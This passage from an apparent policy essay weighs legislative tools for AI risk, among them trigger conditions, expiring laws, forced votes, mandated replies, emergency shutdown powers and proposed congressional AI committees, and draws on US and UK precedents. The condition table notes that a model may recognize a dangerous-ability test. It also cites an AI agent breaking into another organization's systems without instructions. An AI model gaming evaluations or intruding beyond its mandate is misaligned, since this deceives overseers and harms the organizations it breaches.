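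Some triggers depend on an official's decision. In 2002 Congress promised to share insurers' losses from any attack that the Treasury secretary certified as an act of terrorism. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

An AI law could use several kinds of condition, each with its own weakness.

| Condition | Who would know | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power | The developer, and possibly its cloud provider | Misses smaller models with dangerous abilities |
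| A model passes a set score on a test of dangerous ability | The testing center or an outside evaluator | The model may recognize the test, or the score may be too uncertain |
| An AI agent breaks into another organization's computers without instructions to do so | The victim and the developer | Either may notice late or keep quiet |
| An official finds that a danger is imminent | The official | The official may never make the finding |

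Uncertainty in test scores is a serious problem. If a law had imposed duties on models with time horizons above 16 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's range for that model was so wide. CSIS found that American states and foreign governments still disagree about key definitions, and noted that such details have often delayed legislation.

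An incident is easier to recognize, but it comes after some harm, which may be acceptable if the incident is small and the feared harm is large. If Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring outside audits as soon as any developer's agents broke into another company's systems, the audits would have become compulsory in July 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, without a vote in September. Members would have had to write that condition two years before anyone had seen such a breach, though witnesses had already warned of AI systems breaking into other computers.

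Trigger laws are particularly useful when legislators disagree about how likely a danger is. If a duty would cost $10 billion once triggered, a skeptic who sees a 2% chance of that happening would put the expected cost to developers at $200 million. Someone who puts the chance at 50% gets a law they consider as likely as not to apply. Both can vote for it without changing their minds about the danger. A trigger won't win over members who think the duty would be a bad idea even after an incident.

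### Laws that expire

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that laws with an end date suit newly recognized risks. Legislators can act on thin evidence, watch what happens and decide again when they know more. Supporters must also win a second vote to keep a temporary law, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless opponents overcome the obstacles to repeal.

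Congress set end dates for 16 of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, with some changes. The government used one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That power lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored it but banned bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress didn't renew it. The end dates gave members who disliked the program a chance to change it, but it had run secretly for years before they knew enough to object.

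An end date can also cause a law to lapse when most people want to keep it. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, although members of both parties wanted to renew it. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, wanted changes, and then the government shut down. Congress revived the law six weeks later in the bill that reopened the government. A reporting duty for AI developers could lapse in the same way.

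The choice of which provisions expire therefore affects who benefits if Congress does nothing. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing program would end after seven years without congressional action, which favors opponents of regulation. The June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan instead put the end date on its limits on state law, so inaction would have returned power to the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, and ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts against what it called a "ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call.

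Like a trigger, an end date makes agreement easier because it limits how much the losing side gives up. An end date produces information only if the law funds someone to collect it.

### Votes that nobody can block

By the late 1980s, the Pentagon wanted to close bases it no longer needed, and most members of Congress agreed that it should, as long as the bases were in other people's districts. Congress solved this with a special procedure:

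1. The defense secretary proposes a list of bases to close.
2. An independent commission reviews the list, holds hearings and can change it.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the whole list within 45 days.

Five rounds of base closures between 1988 and 2005 shut more than 100 major bases, and Congress never blocked a closure list. In 2005 the House rejected a resolution of disapproval by 324 votes to 85. But the 2005 round cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $21 billion, and Congress refused to use the process again when the Pentagon later asked for another round.

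The procedure worked because members shared a goal and disagreed only about who should bear the burden. On AI, they disagree about the goal itself, so a commission could hardly produce a package on superintelligence that they would agree to accept before knowing what was in it.

A narrower version could still help by guaranteeing a floor vote within 60 days on any bill that a committee approves with bipartisan support. It would have helped H.R. 9363, the stalled bill on the testing center. This is the only design here that addresses delays not caused by missing information or disagreement. The Senate would find it harder to adopt this rule because changing Senate rules in the ordinary way also requires broad support.

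### Making somebody answer

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created a committee of independent advisers, now called the Climate Change Committee, which reports to Parliament each year on the government's progress in cutting emissions. Ministers must respond in Parliament by 15 October. Unlike the convention on select committee reports, this duty is in a statute, so a court can enforce it. Campaigners have sued the government under other duties in the act, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that its plans for meeting its targets were unlawful, so ministers had to rewrite them.

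Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to respond to its advisers' reports, but not to follow their advice. In 2023, after well over a decade of reports and replies, the advisers said they were less confident than a year earlier that Britain would meet its later targets. The House of Commons passed the act by 463 votes to 3, a level of agreement that AI legislation doesn't have. A later Parliament can also repeal the act, and in 2025 the Conservative Party promised to do so.

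The United States has a similar arrangement for transport accidents. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing. The board cannot enforce its recommendations. Agencies and companies still adopt most of them, but others wait a long time. From about 1970 the board urged railroads to install systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Congress required them in October 2008, a month after a crash killed 25 people in Los Angeles, and railroads finished installing them at the end of 2020.

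An AI version of the climate act's duty could cost little. Andy Burnham chose to make the AI Security Institute's November warning public. Under a similar duty, the institute would publish its assessment every year, and ministers would have to respond by a set date. In the United States, the testing center could report and the commerce secretary could reply.

Congress could not bind itself so firmly. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and a court would be unlikely to order a committee to hold a vote. But a chamber could adopt a rule that a committee must publish its findings within, say, 90 days of hearing evidence of a catastrophic risk. Members could still disagree, but they would have to give voters their reasons for doing nothing.

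### Emergency powers

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations. It would include emergency authority to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would let states pass stronger laws. The sponsors had not finished the text and were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice.

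Emergency power lets Congress debate once and leave the urgent decision to an official. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would work similarly. California released its own recommendations the day before the SAFE AI outline. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on the trade blog Bureau of AI, noted that such proposals assume someone can recognize a catastrophe before it happens. It raised the questions of what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one and whether anyone had ever tested the procedure.

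Air pollution law offers an example of a workable emergency power. In November 1971, smoke and dust built up over Birmingham, Alabama, during several days of still air. The new Environmental Protection Agency got a court order that closed or cut back 23 industrial plants, and the order was lifted when the weather changed. Air monitors had given officials a pollution measurement to act on, and the plants could shut down and start again. A developer can also shut down a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

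Officials may also fail to act even when they have the power and the evidence. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The agency grounded the planes three days later, after most other countries had done so.

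The opposite danger is an emergency that never ends. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 remained in force for decades because each president renewed it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 to preserve his border wall emergency. An AI law could avoid this by making each order expire after a few weeks unless a court or Congress extended it.

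Emergency power saves time only after someone has recognized a danger. The reporting duties in the SAFE AI outline and the kill switch bill may therefore matter more than the power to stop a model.

### A new committee?

The last approach is to help Congress understand warnings better. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. Its full studies usually took a year or more, so a revived office would have to publish faster to avoid describing models that developers had already replaced.

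Much more of the debate in the autumn of 2026 was about committees. In September, Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to set up a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. He wanted the committee to have bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and the ability to recommend legislation, according to the Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He argued that Congress didn't have to settle experts' disputes about timelines first. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called for a bipartisan select committee, according to Keith's (2026) *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, published on 29 September.

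House Democrats set up their own AI commission in December 2025, with Lieu among its co-chairs (Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025)), but a party commission can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. In March 2026, Mark Warner and the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds planned a bill for a national commission on AI policy (Rundle's *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (2026)). By the autumn, House Democrats were preparing a select committee with subpoena power, LaCasse reported, citing Politico.

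The idea then became part of a contest for the Senate leadership. On 12 November Van Hollen announced a challenge to Chuck Schumer and put AI at the center of it (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). A week later John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI, and asked them to consider a select committee that would work alongside the existing ones (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He added that it would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust" on AI, an argument that probably had little appeal for Republicans.

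Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House and Senate committee that would take evidence from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation. Meanwhile, the Senate would move ahead with bills that already had support from both parties, and existing committees would continue their oversight. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he said (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs and would be ready in January.

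Ted Cruz objected to a new select committee, and some of the Democrats who were about to become chairs also worried that it could take the most prominent subject in Congress away from them after they had waited years for those positions. The Commerce Committee alone oversees interstate commerce, science and technology policy and several of the agencies that deal with AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Cruz's opposition could matter even with his party in the minority because senators can filibuster a resolution that creates a committee.

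Committee chairs have had similar worries before. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a House select committee on global warming in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi got the committee but gave it no power to write bills. It held dozens of hearings, and Republicans closed it when they took over the House in 2011. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce.

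Congress has also tried the stronger version, with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which ran from 1946 to 1977. It had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to both the House and the Senate. Its members became experts, and rival committees could not hold up its work. But critics said it had grown too close to the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it. A joint committee on AI would face the same risk, since the companies know most about the technology and would supply many of the witnesses.

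On 20 November, when a senator's proposal for a select committee on AI was reported, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). They chose Schumer as majority leader on 1 December (NPR, *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader*, 2026). Van Hollen had favored changing how the filibuster works, and his defeat makes that less likely, according to Stanton (*Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026). On 3 December, Schumer gave Warner, Sanders and Luján places on his leadership team, in an announcement that does not mention an AI committee (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). Preventing AI's worst harms was still among Democrats' aims on 5 December (Associated Press,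 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

A select committee would mostly help with information. It could subpoena companies for incidents they had kept quiet, keep specialist staff from one year to the next, and spare members from relearning the basics at each hearing. Hickok and Rotenberg would add that it should do this in public. A joint committee might also help the two chambers agree. Neither could supply 60 votes, and a new committee could become another place where bills are blocked if they had to pass through it as well as the old ones.

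Democrats can do a lot without a new committee. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, sponsored the 2024 bill to establish the testing center and is in line to replace Cruz as chair. She could schedule a markup of a similar bill in January.
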